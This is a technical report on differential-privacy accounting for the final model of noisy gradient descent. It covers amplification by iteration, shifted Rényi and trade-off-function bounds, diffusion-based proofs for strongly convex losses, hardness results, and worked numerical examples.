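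With a non-convex loss, such as a neural network's, gradient descent can amplify a small difference between two runs by more than a constant factor. If two runs differ by a tiny amount but sit on opposite sides of a ridge, gradient descent takes them into different valleys, and the final weights show which side each run started on. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* identifies these boundaries between valleys as the main reason existing arguments for convergent bounds fail without convexity. Researchers have also constructed losses for which the final weights retain all of the signal from early training.

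### What stands in the way of a general bound

Composition cannot account for forgetting, in which noise from later steps masks what earlier steps revealed about a record. A dominating pair describes what one step reveals to someone who already knows the previous model. A step that does not use the record reveals nothing new about it and adds nothing to the total privacy loss, but it cannot lower the total either. Cebere and colleagues explain that the accountant cannot simply reduce the total to reflect the noise in such steps, because the record may have influenced their gradients. Without knowing more about those gradients, the accountant can rely only on the post-processing property, which guarantees that these steps do not increase the privacy loss. A proof that accounts for forgetting must track some quantity from step to step, such as how far apart training runs with and without the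 record can be, as the proofs for convex losses do.

The worst case is also much harder to find. In white-box accounting, it is a gradient of length C. When the intermediate models are hidden, the dataset and loss determine a function G_t for each step, and the search runs over all such functions. Even in one dimension, checking only the extremes can miss the worst case. Steinke and colleagues combine a linear loss with a regularizer that shrinks the weights. With T = 3, σ = 1, a sampling rate of 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, they find ε = 2.222 without shrinkage and 2.182 when each step erases the previous weights, but 2.274 when each step halves them.

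Random batches require a sum as well as the integral. A record may or may not enter each of the T batches, so the distribution of θ_T is a mixture over 2^T possible histories, or about 10³⁰¹ when T = 1,000. The white-box calculation has the same number of histories, but its mixture factors into T separate two-way choices.

For a linear loss, only the number of times the record was used matters, which leaves T + 1 terms. With the halving regularizer, a use at the last step counts 1, a use one step earlier counts ½, and so on. Every pattern of use then gives a different total, so the terms can no longer be grouped this way. Steinke and colleagues round the totals up to a coarse grid, which they expect to raise ε by no more than about 5%. Dong and Ganesh face the same rapid growth in the number of participation patterns in training with correlated noise.

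Clipping makes the analysis harder even when the loss is convex. A loss is M-smooth if its gradient changes between any two models by at most M times the distance between them. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) restates a standard lemma that gradient steps on a convex, M-smooth loss are non-expansive for learning rates up to 2/M, meaning that they never move two models further apart. The lemma assumes unclipped gradients, and its conclusion can fail when they are clipped.

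Take a single record with loss ½(x² + 10y²), so that M = 10, and use a learning rate of 0.1 with C = 1. Two models at (4, 0.3) and (6, 0.8) have gradients (4, 3) and (6, 8):

| | First model | Second model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (4, 0.3) | (6, 0.8) | 2.06 |
| After a plain gradient step | (3.6, 0) | (5.4, 0) | 1.80 |
| After a clipped step | (3.92, 0.24) | (5.94, 0.72) | 2.08 |

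Clipping shortens both gradients to length 1. This reduces the second model's gradient more, and that model now moves back along the x-axis more slowly than the first.

The increase here is tiny, but the available guarantees allow a much larger one. Kong and Ribero (2025), in *Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-traversed DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses*, prove that a clipped step with a small enough learning rate multiplies distances by at most a factor that approaches √2 as the loss becomes convex. Over 25 steps, a factor of √2 per step compounds to about 5,800. Their alternative bound allows any learning rate and adds up to 2ηC to the distance at each step. Neither bound shows that clipping increases distances this much over a whole run, but a proof has to allow for it.

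The last obstacle is that nobody knows the smoothness constants of real networks. Kong and Ribero's analysis requires a learning rate of at most 1/(2(M + m)), where m measures how far the loss is from convex. They write that work in this area commonly assumes the trainer knows M. Measuring curvature during a run gives only a lower bound on M, because the constant has to hold for every possible record and every parameter setting that training could reach. The measurement would also use the private data. In networks with ReLU units, whose output has kinks, the gradient can jump, and then no finite M exists.

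### What "intractable" can mean

It would be easy to call this whole problem intractable, but the word covers three quite different situations.

*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a non-convex loss for which the final model of DP-SGD leaks as much as all the intermediate models together. Any guarantee that covers every loss must therefore be at least as large as the white-box ε. Proving a smaller ε requires restricting the losses, or the training algorithm, enough to exclude such examples.

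A better bound may exist for the networks that people train in practice, but nobody can currently prove one. *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent* (Chourasia, Ye and Shokri, 2021) names non-smooth losses, non-convex losses and stochastic updates as the remaining challenge. Later proofs handle stochastic updates when the loss is convex. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* leaves open whether convergent bounds can be proved without convexity, and says that a proof would probably need new techniques. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) says that tight bounds on how much one record can change the result are still unavailable for general non-convex training. A new theorem could help here, provided that a trainer can check its assumptions.

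Finally, a bound may be known exactly but take too long to compute, even when the outputs are visible. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, gave an exact formula for combining mechanisms that each have their own ε and δ. The formula sums over every subset of the mechanisms, and they proved that computing it is #P-complete, or as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates it to any desired accuracy, so the hardness matters little in practice. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) finds another #P-complete sum in a Rényi bound for training with correlated noise.

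Nobody appears to have proved that the ε of the final model of noisy gradient descent is computationally hard to calculate, or even to approximate. The nearest results concern arbitrary programs that flip coins but contain no loops. Gaboardi, Nissim and Purser (2019) showed in *The Complexity of Verifying Loop-Free Programs as Differentially Private* that deciding whether such a program is ε-differentially private is complete for coNP^#P, a class at least as hard as #P counting problems. Approximating the program's privacy level is NP-hard.

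The proof encodes a logical formula in a program. The program picks values x and y at random and outputs x with a secret bit that it sometimes flips. The chance of a flip depends on how many choices of y satisfy the formula for that x. If at most half of them do for every x, the flip probability stays between ¼ and ½ and the program is ln 3-differentially private. If more than half do for even one x, the flip probability for that x drops below ¼ and the guarantee fails. Checking privacy therefore means searching for an x that breaks the guarantee and counting the satisfying choices of y for each candidate.

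*The Complexity of Verifying Boolean Programs as Differentially Private* (2023) shows that verifying differential privacy is considerably harder for programs with loops, but still decidable on finite data. It cites an earlier proof that a version of the problem with infinite data is undecidable.

Analysing noisy gradient descent resembles these problems because it involves searching for the worst dataset and summing over hidden paths. But the hardness proof relies on a program that can evaluate any formula exactly, whereas DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise to a bounded sum at every step. Extending the theorem to DP-SGD would require encoding formulas in a loss and showing that the encoding still works despite the noise.

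## Proofs for convex losses: how later noise protects earlier data

For convex losses, noise added in later steps provably hides what earlier steps revealed. The proofs compare two training runs that start from the same θ₀, one with a given record in its dataset and one without, and bound how far apart the runs can be at each step. Feldman and colleagues introduced this argument in 2018 and called it privacy amplification by iteration.

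The setting is Noisy-SGD, where every gradient has length at most L. Let the noise on the gradient sum have standard deviation σL in each coordinate. Adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most L, so in one step it moves the model by at most

$$u=\frac{\eta L}{b},$$

while the noise moves each coordinate by a random amount with standard deviation σu. (Under the replace definition, which Feldman and colleagues use, a record can move the model by 2u, and the Rényi bounds derived below become four times larger.)

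### Divergence after a shift

Rényi divergence is awkward to follow through a training step. Two models at slightly different fixed points have infinite divergence until noise blurs them. Ordinary distance is easy to follow, but a small distance alone guarantees no privacy. The shifted Rényi divergence combines the two:

$$D_\lambda^{(z)}(P\,\|\,Q)=\inf\big\{D_\lambda(P'\,\|\,Q):\ W_\infty(P,P')\le z\big\}.$$

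The condition W_∞(P, P′) ≤ z means that one can pair draws from P with draws from P′ so that the two draws in each pair are at most z apart. One may therefore move every outcome of P by up to z before measuring the divergence. For two point masses a distance z apart, the ordinary divergence is infinite and the z-shifted divergence is zero.

Each training step consists of a gradient update followed by noise, and there is one lemma for each part. The contraction lemma covers the update. Suppose ψ and ψ′ are non-expansive maps whose outputs differ by at most s at any point. Then

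$$D_\lambda^{(z+s)}\big(\psi(X)\,\|\,\psi'(X')\big)\le D_\lambda^{(z)}(X\,\|\,X').$$

To prove it, let Y be the shifted version of X that attains the right-hand side, so Y lies within z of X. By post-processing, applying ψ′ to both Y and X′ cannot increase their divergence. ψ(Y) lies within z of ψ(X) because ψ is non-expansive, and ψ′(Y) lies within s of ψ(Y). So ψ′(Y) lies within z + s of ψ(X) and is an allowed shifted version of it. If both runs apply the same update, s = 0 and the shift does not grow.

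The shift-reduction lemma covers the noise. If Z and Z′ are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation τ per coordinate, then for any a ≥ 0

$$D_\lambda^{(z)}(X+Z\,\|\,X'+Z')\le D_\lambda^{(z+a)}(X\,\|\,X')+\frac{\lambda a^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

Noise thus removes an amount a from the shift, at a cost of λa²/2τ² in divergence. For z = 0, let X + W be the best shifted version of X, with W no longer than a, and write

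$$X+Z=(X+W)+(Z-W).$$

An attacker who sees both terms separately can do at least as well as one who sees only their sum. Comparing X + W with X′ contributes the a-shifted divergence. Given X + W, the term Z − W is Gaussian noise whose centre has moved by at most a, so comparing it with Z′ contributes at most λa²/2τ². For larger z, we split W into a part of length at most z, which stays in the shift, and a remainder of length at most a.

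Applying both lemmas at every step gives the general bound. Let s_t be how far the record can move the model at step t (u if its batch is in use, 0 otherwise), and let a_t be the amount of shift removed there. If the running total of s_t − a_t never drops below zero and ends at zero, then

$$D_\lambda(\theta_T\,\|\,\theta'_T)\le\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2u^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t^2 .$$

The amounts a_t appear only in the proof and do not affect training, so one can choose them to minimize the bound.

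### A record used once

Suppose training uses a record at one step only, and m steps add noise from then on, including that one. The shift rises to u once and has to return to zero. Removing all of it immediately costs u². Removing it in m equal pieces costs m(u/m)² = u²/m, which is the least possible, and gives

$$D_\lambda(\theta_T\,\|\,\theta'_T)\le\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2 m}.$$

A Gaussian test with μ = 1/(σ√m) has exactly this divergence. Linear losses attain this value, so no better constant is possible. They are the worst case here because their gradient steps move both models equally and so never bring them closer.

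In a single pass over n records, one per step, n noisy steps protect the first record, but only one protects the last. The last record is therefore protected no better than if every model were visible, so a guarantee that covers every record is no stronger. Feldman and colleagues even out the protection by stopping at a random step and releasing that model. Averaged over the stopping time, every record's Rényi bound then scales as (log n)/n, provided the noise is large enough for the chosen Rényi order λ.

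The trainer can also put public data at the end. With m public records after the private ones, the noise from at least m later steps protects every private record, so the trainer can reduce the noise by a factor of about √m. Unlike amplification by subsampling, this does not require the order of the records to be random or secret. That helps when the data is spread across many devices, because hiding which devices take part in each step can require all of them to communicate at every step.

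Balle and colleagues generalised the argument in 2019 and showed that the protection improves exponentially with the number of later steps if the loss is strongly convex. Such a loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, so gradient steps on it shrink distances by a factor c < 1 and remove part of the shift without any noise. For a record used once, the best choice of a_t then gives exactly the μ worked out earlier for quadratic losses, with c as the shrinking factor and m as the number of steps.

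### Why many passes need another idea

With full batches, the record adds u to the shift at every step, so the proof has to remove Tu in total over T steps. Removing u at each step gives the smallest bound, λT/(2σ²). White-box accounting gives the same bound, so hiding the intermediate models does not improve it.

The argument does better when the trainer cycles through the batches in a fixed order. Say one pass takes l steps. Each use of the record adds u, and the proof can spread its removal over the l steps until the next use. Only a record in the final batch runs out of time, and its last use costs a full u². After E passes the bound is

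$$D_\lambda(\theta_T\,\|\,\theta'_T)\le\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2}\Big(1+\frac{E-1}{l}\Big),$$

compared with λE/(2σ²) if every model is visible. With 100 passes of 100 batches each, the factor is 1.99 instead of 100.

This greatly reduces the bound, but the bound still grows with every pass, whatever the choice of a_t. For linear losses on an unbounded parameter space, the actual privacy loss grows too, as the earlier formula for constant gradients shows.

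### A bounded domain stops the growth

Altschuler and Talwar avoided this problem in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Projection keeps every model inside the set K, so if K has diameter D, the two runs are never more than D apart. The proof can therefore ignore everything before step T − R and start there with a shift of D. That shift is large enough to move one run's distribution onto the other's, so the shifted divergence there is zero, however long training has already lasted. Projecting onto a convex set is also non-expansive, so the argument still holds when the training steps include projections.

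For full batches the rest is a short calculation. The last R steps add Ru to the shift, and the proof must remove D + Ru in R pieces. Writing T̄ = D/u = Dn/(Lη),

$$D_\lambda(\theta_T\,\|\,\theta'_T)\le\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2u^2}\cdot\frac{(D+Ru)^2}{R}=\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2}\Big(R+2\bar T+\frac{\bar T^2}{R}\Big).$$

R must leave enough steps to remove the starting distance D without including too many uses of the record. The best choice is R = T̄ (rounded up to a whole number), which gives a bound of 2λT̄/σ² that doesn't depend on T. White-box accounting gives λT/(2σ²), so the new bound is smaller once training runs for more than 4T̄ steps.

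Random batches make the proof harder because it must also use amplification by subsampling. Altschuler and Talwar give both runs the same batches and rewrite the second run so that it uses the first run's dataset. This requires a correction whenever the batch contains the differing record, and they add that correction to the noise. They then split each noise draw into two independent parts, one of which includes the correction.

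Suppose the attacker sees the part with the correction for the last R steps. This reveals R subsampled Gaussian releases, each with divergence of order λq²/σ², where q = b/n. Given those values, the two runs apply identical non-expansive updates from starting points at most D apart. The other part of the noise hides this distance, at a cost of order λD²/(σ²u²R). The total is smallest, up to constants, when R is about T̄, which gives the main theorem:

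$$D_\lambda(\theta_T\,\|\,\theta'_T)\;\lesssim\;\frac{\lambda q^2}{\sigma^2}\,\min\Big\{T,\ \frac{Dn}{L\eta}\Big\}.$$

The symbol ≲ hides a constant factor. The bound grows with T during a burn-in period of T̄ steps, which is of order Dn/(Lη), and then stays flat. The record enters a batch with probability b/n and then shifts the model by at most ηL/b, so its average shift is at most ηL/n per step. At that rate, the record would take about T̄ steps to move one run across the whole domain.

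This form of the theorem applies only when the noise multiplier is above 8√2 ≈ 11.3, and it restricts the order λ. Trainers often use much less noise. For other settings, the paper gives a version with explicit constants that holds for any σ and λ and is minimised numerically over R and the noise split.

The matching lower bound shows that the plateau cannot be much lower in general. The proof uses a model with one parameter confined to the interval from −D/2 to D/2. In one dataset every loss is zero, so training is a symmetric random walk. In the other, a single record has a linear loss of slope L that pushes the walk to the right whenever that record is in the batch. The attacker guesses that the record was present if the final parameter is positive.

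Projections at the ends of the interval make the exact distributions hard to compute, so the proof replaces the biased walk with one that is easier to analyse and no more likely to end up positive. The replacement walk starts at the left end of the interval with 0.75 Dn/(Lη) steps remaining, and has no projection there. The push moves it about 0.75D to the right, reaching around D/4, while the noise over the same steps has a standard deviation of at most 0.032D. The proof shows that the replacement walk ends up positive at least 89% of the time, compared with 50% for the symmetric walk.

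The result is tight only up to a large constant factor. The lower bound's constant is 10⁻⁷, which was not optimised, and the proof covers only noise that is small compared with the domain, where the record is easy to detect. The theorem establishes how the worst-case leakage scales with T, n, D, L and η, but a trainer cannot use it to check whether a particular ε is within, say, 20% of the best possible value.

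### A worked case

Suppose a trainer fits logistic regression to 10,000 records whose feature vectors have length at most 1. Gradients then also have length at most 1, so L = 1, and the smoothness constant M = 1/4 allows learning rates up to 2/M = 8. The trainer keeps the weights in a ball of radius 1 (D = 2), uses full batches with η = 2, and sets σ = 200. This noise is added to the sum of 10,000 gradients, so its standard deviation on their average is only 0.02.

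Here T̄ = (2 × 10,000)/(1 × 2) = 10,000, so the bound stops growing at 4T̄ = 40,000 steps. At δ = 10⁻⁵, taking the smaller of the two bounds and converting μ exactly gives:

| Steps T | μ, all models visible | ε, all models visible | μ, final model only | ε, final model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 4.4 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 160,000 | 2 | 10.0 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 33.1 | 1 | 4.4 |

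With full batches, though, 40,000 steps means 40,000 passes over the data, and few people would train that long. The plateau is more relevant with smaller batches, because T̄ is measured in steps rather than passes. With b = 100 and σ = 2, the noise on the average gradient is again 0.02 and T̄ is still 10,000 steps, but that is only 100 passes. In a rough calculation that treats the subsampled steps as Gaussian, the bound again flattens near 40,000 steps, or 400 passes, at a μ slightly above 1.

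Long training can be worthwhile even for convex problems. In theory, a single pass of Noisy-SGD achieves the best possible worst-case error on new data, but typical problems are easier than the worst case, and more passes usually improve accuracy.

### The same argument with trade-off functions

The exact conversions in that table rely on a later result. The 2022 theorem bounds Rényi divergence, and converting such a bound to ε loses some precision. Bok, Su and Altschuler (2024), in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy*, prove the corresponding bounds directly for the attacker's trade-off function. (Altschuler, Bok and Talwar also published a journal version of the Rényi analysis in 2024.)

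One cannot simply replace the divergence in the old proof with a trade-off function. A Rényi proof fixes one order λ and needs only a shift that is nearly optimal for that order, whereas a trade-off function needs one shift that works at every false positive rate. Bok and colleagues solve this by constructing the shifted models explicitly. Write φ and φ′ for the gradient updates on the two datasets, and θ_k and θ′_k for the two runs. A third, imaginary run starts at θ̃_τ = θ′_τ and follows

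$$\tilde\theta_{k+1}=w_{k+1}\,\varphi(\theta_k)+(1-w_{k+1})\,\varphi'(\tilde\theta_k)+Z_{k+1},$$

with the same noise as the first run. The weights w_k lie between 0 and 1, and the last one equals 1, so the imaginary run begins as one real run and ends as the other. (With a bounded domain, each step also includes the projection.) At each step it differs from the second run's update by at most some amount a_k, which the Gaussian noise hides. Combining these steps gives μ-GDP with

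$$\mu=\frac{1}{\sigma u}\sqrt{\sum_{k=\tau+1}^{T}a_k^2}.$$

The optimisation over the amounts a_k is the same as before, but it now gives an entire trade-off curve. For full batches on a bounded domain, the curve has parameter μ = 2√T̄/σ when T̄ is a whole number. In the worked case, this gives ε = 4.4, compared with 5.3 from the simplest Rényi conversion.

The gain is larger for strongly convex losses, where Bok and colleagues obtain the exact answer for full batches:

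$$\mu=\frac1\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-c^{T}}{1+c^{T}}\cdot\frac{1+c}{1-c}} .$$

Quadratic losses attain this bound for learning rates up to 2/(M + m), where m is the minimum curvature, so no analysis can improve it without further assumptions. The bound does not require a bounded domain. If each step shrinks distances by a factor of c = 0.9, the final model never reveals more than 19 visible steps would, however long training lasts. The previous Rényi bound was twice as large, so this one gives the same Rényi guarantee with half the noise variance. Other proofs for strongly convex losses compare training with a continuous diffusion.

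Bok and colleagues also tested their accounting on regularised logistic regression for MNIST's handwritten digits, with batches in a fixed cycle. All three methods below analyse the same training runs at δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Passes over the data | ε, all models visible | ε, earlier Rényi bound | ε, shifted interpolation | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.5 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 90.1% |
| 100 | 49.9 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 90.9% |
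| 200 | 83.8 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 91.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from hiding the intermediate models, which the earlier Rényi bound already accounted for. With shifted interpolation, the trainer can double the number of passes for about the same ε. The extra passes raise accuracy by only about 0.5 to 1 point, so the practical benefit in this example is more a smaller ε than a better model.

For random batches, the trade-off version combines many subsampled Gaussian curves. The result has no simple formula, so an accountant has to evaluate it numerically.

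### Where the proof uses each assumption

| Assumption | Role in the proof | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Convex loss | Makes gradient steps non-expansive, as the contraction lemma requires | A step can enlarge the shift faster than noise removes it |
| M-smooth loss, learning rate at most 2/M | Also needed for the contraction lemma | The trainer can smooth the loss first, for example by averaging it over small Gaussian changes to the weights |
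| Gradients of length at most L | Limits how far one record moves the model in a step | A limit on how much two records' gradients can differ is enough |
| Domain of diameter D | Limits the shift to D when the last R steps begin | The bound grows forever for some convex losses, though not for strongly convex ones |
| No clipping | Keeps each update a true gradient step, so that the contraction lemma applies | A clipped step can move two models further apart |

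The gradient condition is weaker than it looks because a regulariser, such as a penalty on large weights, contributes the same gradient on both datasets. This contribution cancels in the comparison, so the regulariser's gradients can be arbitrarily large without affecting L. Smoothness on a bounded domain also implies some limit on the gradients, although a directly measured L may be much smaller than that limit.

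Altschuler and Talwar consider the bounded domain a mild requirement, because accuracy guarantees for convex training also depend on a similar distance. But the plateau in μ grows with the size of the domain, as √D, so if a trainer chooses a very large domain to be safe, any realistic training run will end before μ reaches the plateau.

The assumption that gradients are not clipped is the hardest to satisfy in practice, since DP-SGD clips them by definition. For generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, the clipped gradients are the gradients of another convex loss, so the theorem applies to that loss instead. For other convex models, *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* leaves clipping as an open problem. Assumptions weaker than convexity or smoothness require different bounds.

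Some common training choices also fall outside the theorem. If the learning rate decays as t^(−κ) for some κ between 0 and 1, the Rényi bound keeps growing after the burn-in, as T^κ instead of T. Optimisers that adapt their step sizes to past gradients can let early data influence every later step. The guarantee covers only the last iterate, but some trainers release an average of the models from many steps, which is provably less private than the last model when batches follow a fixed cycle.

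### Participants who see the model only at intervals

Amplification by iteration can also help when some intermediate models are visible. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy*, published in 2025, applies shifted interpolation to training without a central server. Each user who receives the model takes K noisy gradient steps on local data, then passes it to a randomly chosen neighbour in the network. Users see the model only when it reaches them.

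Suppose user i updates the model and user j receives it t rounds later. The steps taken by users in between add noise that helps to hide i's data. The paper's bound for strongly convex losses tends to the following value as the contraction factor c approaches 1:

$$\mu=\frac1\sigma\sqrt{\frac{K}{t}} .$$

The shift argument gives the same result directly, because i's K steps add Ku to the shift and the proof removes it over Kt noisy steps. For c = 1, the paper gives a smaller value, √K/(σ√(tK + 1)), which cannot be right. With one local step and immediate delivery (K = t = 1), this formula gives 0.71/σ, but a single Gaussian step on a linear loss has μ = 1/σ.

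The time t is random, so the analysis averages the trade-off functions over the distribution of the model's first arrival at j. Users far from i in the network tend to see the model later and learn less about i's data. The model also returns to j repeatedly. The proof bounds the number of visits and composes the privacy loss across them, so the total loss still grows with training time. The guarantee only covers what one user learns, and users who pool what they saw could learn more.

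The paper also compares accounting methods at the same ε by training a small convolutional network on MNIST with 256 users, where tighter accounting allows less noise. At ε = 5 on a sparsely connected network, test accuracy was 64.7% with the earlier Rényi method, 70.6% when that method used exact arrival times, and 79.2% with trade-off functions. But the convolutional network's loss is not convex, and for non-convex losses the paper's bound composes user i's K local steps and does not account for the noise that other users add afterwards. The accuracy gains therefore come from better accounting of when and how often users see the model, not from amplification by iteration.

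## Proofs for strongly convex losses by comparison with a diffusion

A second technique directly tracks the Rényi divergence between two training runs in continuous time, instead of the distance between them as in the shift argument. For strongly convex losses, this technique gives a privacy bound that converges as the number of training steps grows, without confining the parameters to a bounded set.

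In *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, Chourasia, Ye and Shokri compare full-batch noisy gradient descent with a Langevin diffusion. This is a process that drifts continuously downhill on the loss F while random noise jostles it:

$$d\theta=-\nabla F(\theta)\,dt+\sqrt2\,\tau\,dW .$$

The diffusion is driven by Brownian motion W, and τ sets the noise level. Noisy gradient descent approximates this diffusion in discrete steps of length η. Earlier privacy proofs used this approximation only for runs that had almost reached the diffusion's limiting distribution, which required very small learning rates.

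Chourasia and colleagues instead build a continuous process that exactly matches the real algorithm at the end of every step. At the start of a step, each run moves along the average of the two datasets' gradients. The process then gradually adds the noise and the difference between the gradients. Because the match is exact, the proof has no discretisation error to bound.

### Old differences fade while new ones arrive

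During each step, the differing record pushes the two runs apart and the noise blurs the difference. How quickly the noise does this depends on the shape of the distributions, which the log-Sobolev inequality controls. A distribution satisfies it with constant ν if, for every smooth function f,

$$\mathbb E[f^2\log f^2]-\mathbb E[f^2]\log\mathbb E[f^2]\;\le\;\frac2\nu\,\mathbb E\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 .$$

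The left side measures how unevenly f² is spread, and the right side measures the average squared slope of f, so a function cannot vary much overall if it is nearly flat wherever the distribution has its mass. A Gaussian with standard deviation s in each coordinate satisfies the inequality with ν = 1/s². For a distribution with two distant peaks, ν is close to zero, because f can take a different value on each peak and change only in the empty region between them.

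In the privacy proof, f is a power of the ratio between the two runs' densities. If the runs are easy to tell apart, this ratio varies a lot, so it must be steep somewhere the runs are likely to land. Noise flattens steep ratios fastest, so it reduces the divergence at a rate proportional to the divergence.

Suppose the loss is M-smooth with minimum curvature m, the learning rate is below 1/M, and training starts from a suitable Gaussian draw. Then the log-Sobolev constant stays above a fixed level throughout training. With time t measured in steps and D standing for the divergence of order λ, the result in this report's notation is

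$$\frac{dD}{dt}\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\eta m}{2}\,D .$$

The first term is the new leakage from each step, and the second is forgetting. Starting from D = 0, the solution is

$$D_\lambda(\theta_T\,\|\,\theta'_T)\;\le\;\frac{2\lambda}{\eta m\sigma^2}\Big(1-e^{-\eta mT/2}\Big).$$

White-box accounting gives a bound of λT/(2σ²). The new bound grows twice as fast at first, because the proof in effect uses half the noise to hide the current gradient and half to erase differences from earlier steps. It becomes smaller than the white-box bound after about 3.2/(ηm) steps.

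Chourasia and colleagues plot an example with 5,000 records, η = 0.02, m = 1 and noise equivalent to σ = 250. At order λ = 10, the composition bound and the new bound cross near step 160. After 1,000 steps, composition gives a divergence of 0.08 and the new bound gives 0.016. With m = 4, the limit is 0.004.

They also prove that, for the loss ½‖θ − x‖², the bound is at most four times the actual divergence at every step. A later exact result by Bok and colleagues shows that the limit is too high by a factor of about two when ηm is small.

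How much this helps accuracy depends on how long training must run. Chourasia and colleagues show that noisy gradient descent reaches the best possible order of error for smooth, strongly convex losses, up to a factor of log(1/δ) and the loss's curvature constants. It needs about n log n gradient evaluations, compared with n² in an earlier analysis of noisy SGD.

But at the number of steps they recommend, their bound is smaller than the composition bound only by a factor of ¼ log(n²ρ/(λd)), where ρ is the target Rényi bound and d is the number of parameters. With 100,000 records, 1,000 parameters and a target near ε = 1, that is roughly a factor of three in noise variance. The saving is larger when training runs well past that number of steps.

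### Small batches and slow training

Full-batch training is expensive on large datasets, and the bound above does not carry over well to small batches. One can treat each batch as a tiny dataset, but this ignores all the steps in which the record takes no part. Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, handle the two kinds of step separately. If the batch contains the record, they add λ/(2σ²) to the divergence, as composition would. If it does not, both runs apply the same update and the noise multiplies D/λ by

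$$c^2\cdot\frac{1+c^2+\dots+c^{2(t-1)}}{1+c^2+\dots+c^{2t}},\qquad c=1-\eta m,$$

where t is the number of steps taken so far. They also drop the requirement of a Gaussian starting point. For a merely convex loss, c = 1 and the factor is t/(t + 1). Multiplying these factors together recovers the bound of Feldman and colleagues for a record used once, by a completely different proof.

Now let training make E passes over the same l = n/b batches, and let j be the number of noisy steps from the record's last use to the end. With h equal to l/2 rounded down, the bound is

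$$D_\lambda\le\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2}\left[r_h\,\frac{1-c^{2(E-1)(l-h)}}{1-c^{2(l-h)}}+r_j\right],\qquad r_j=\frac{c^{2(j-1)}}{1+c^2+\dots+c^{2(j-1)}} .$$

The first term covers the passes before the last and converges as E grows. The second covers the last pass and equals 1 for a record in the final batch. If the trainer shuffles the records once before forming the batches, the record is equally likely to be in any batch, and an exponential average over j replaces the second term.

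Ye and Shokri compare this with composition in a small example that has 50 records, batches of two, η = 0.02, m = 1 and noise equivalent to σ = 10. Putting these settings into the formulas at order λ = 15 gives the following Rényi divergences:

| Passes | Known batches, all models visible | Known batches, final model only | Random batches, all models visible | Random batches, final model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
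| 1 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.086 | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.087 | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| 40 | 3.000 | 0.087 | 0.120 | 0.025 |

The "known batches" columns are for a record in the last batch. Treating each batch as a tiny dataset would give a limit of 15 here, far above every value in the table.

When the attacker knows the batches, hiding the intermediate models helps from the second pass onwards. With random batches, composition is better for the first eight passes because it uses amplification by subsampling more fully. The figures for random batches are not exactly comparable, however, because the composition figures are for independent sampling and the hidden-state figures are for a single shuffle.

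Ye and Shokri also derive a bound for batches drawn afresh at every step. It converges too, but is higher than the one for shuffling. Known bounds for a single such step show a larger privacy benefit from subsampling, so a better analysis probably exists.

They conclude that, in general, hidden-state accounting helps when training converges slowly or moderately. They prove that their bound for shuffled batches is below the composition bound after 1/(ηm) + n/b passes. This condition is cautious, since it gives 75 passes in the example, where their bound already drops below composition at the ninth.

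The plateau in the privacy bound doesn't help a model that reaches good accuracy in a few passes. By then, composition has added up the privacy losses from only those passes, while the hidden-state bound already includes a substantial privacy loss from the record's most recent use. Old differences also take longer to fade when the loss function is flatter. Weak regularisation makes m small, so accuracy can level off long before the privacy bound does.

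In one version of the paper, Ye and Shokri tested hidden-state accounting on image classifiers. At a fixed privacy budget, it allowed much higher accuracy for regularised logistic regression on fixed image features, which needed many passes over the data. It gave no benefit when they fine-tuned pretrained models, which converged within a few passes.

In logistic regression, the regulariser provides the strong convexity that the theorem requires, and limiting the length of the feature vectors makes the loss smooth and bounds its gradients. Ye and Shokri also clip the gradient of the unregularised loss so that they can add less noise. Their proof that clipping preserves strong convexity works for two classes, but for three or more it assumes that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite, which is false in general. Clipped steps may therefore not contract as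 the theorem requires. The theorem still applies without gradient clipping.

### Privacy and accuracy on the same curve

Upper bounds on privacy loss and error can both be loose, which makes it hard to infer a trade-off from them. In *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025) try to calculate both quantities precisely for linear regression with a ridge penalty r‖θ‖²/2, trained without clipping in a single pass, one record at a time.

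The number of records n and the number of parameters d are both large and of similar size. The features have covariance Σ, whose largest eigenvalue stays bounded as d grows, and the labels are a linear function of the features plus well-behaved noise. Training then closely follows a diffusion with two sources of randomness, the sampling of records and the added privacy noise. For a constant learning rate η = γ/d, gradient noise of standard deviation τ and time t = steps/d, the expected prediction error P_t solves

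$$P_t=P^{\text{flow}}_t+\frac{\gamma^2}{d}\int_0^t\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma^2\Phi_{t-s}^2\big)P_s\,ds+\frac{\gamma^2\tau^2}{2d}\int_0^t\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma\,\Phi_{t-s}^2\big)\,ds,\qquad \Phi_t=e^{-\gamma(\Sigma+rI)t}.$$

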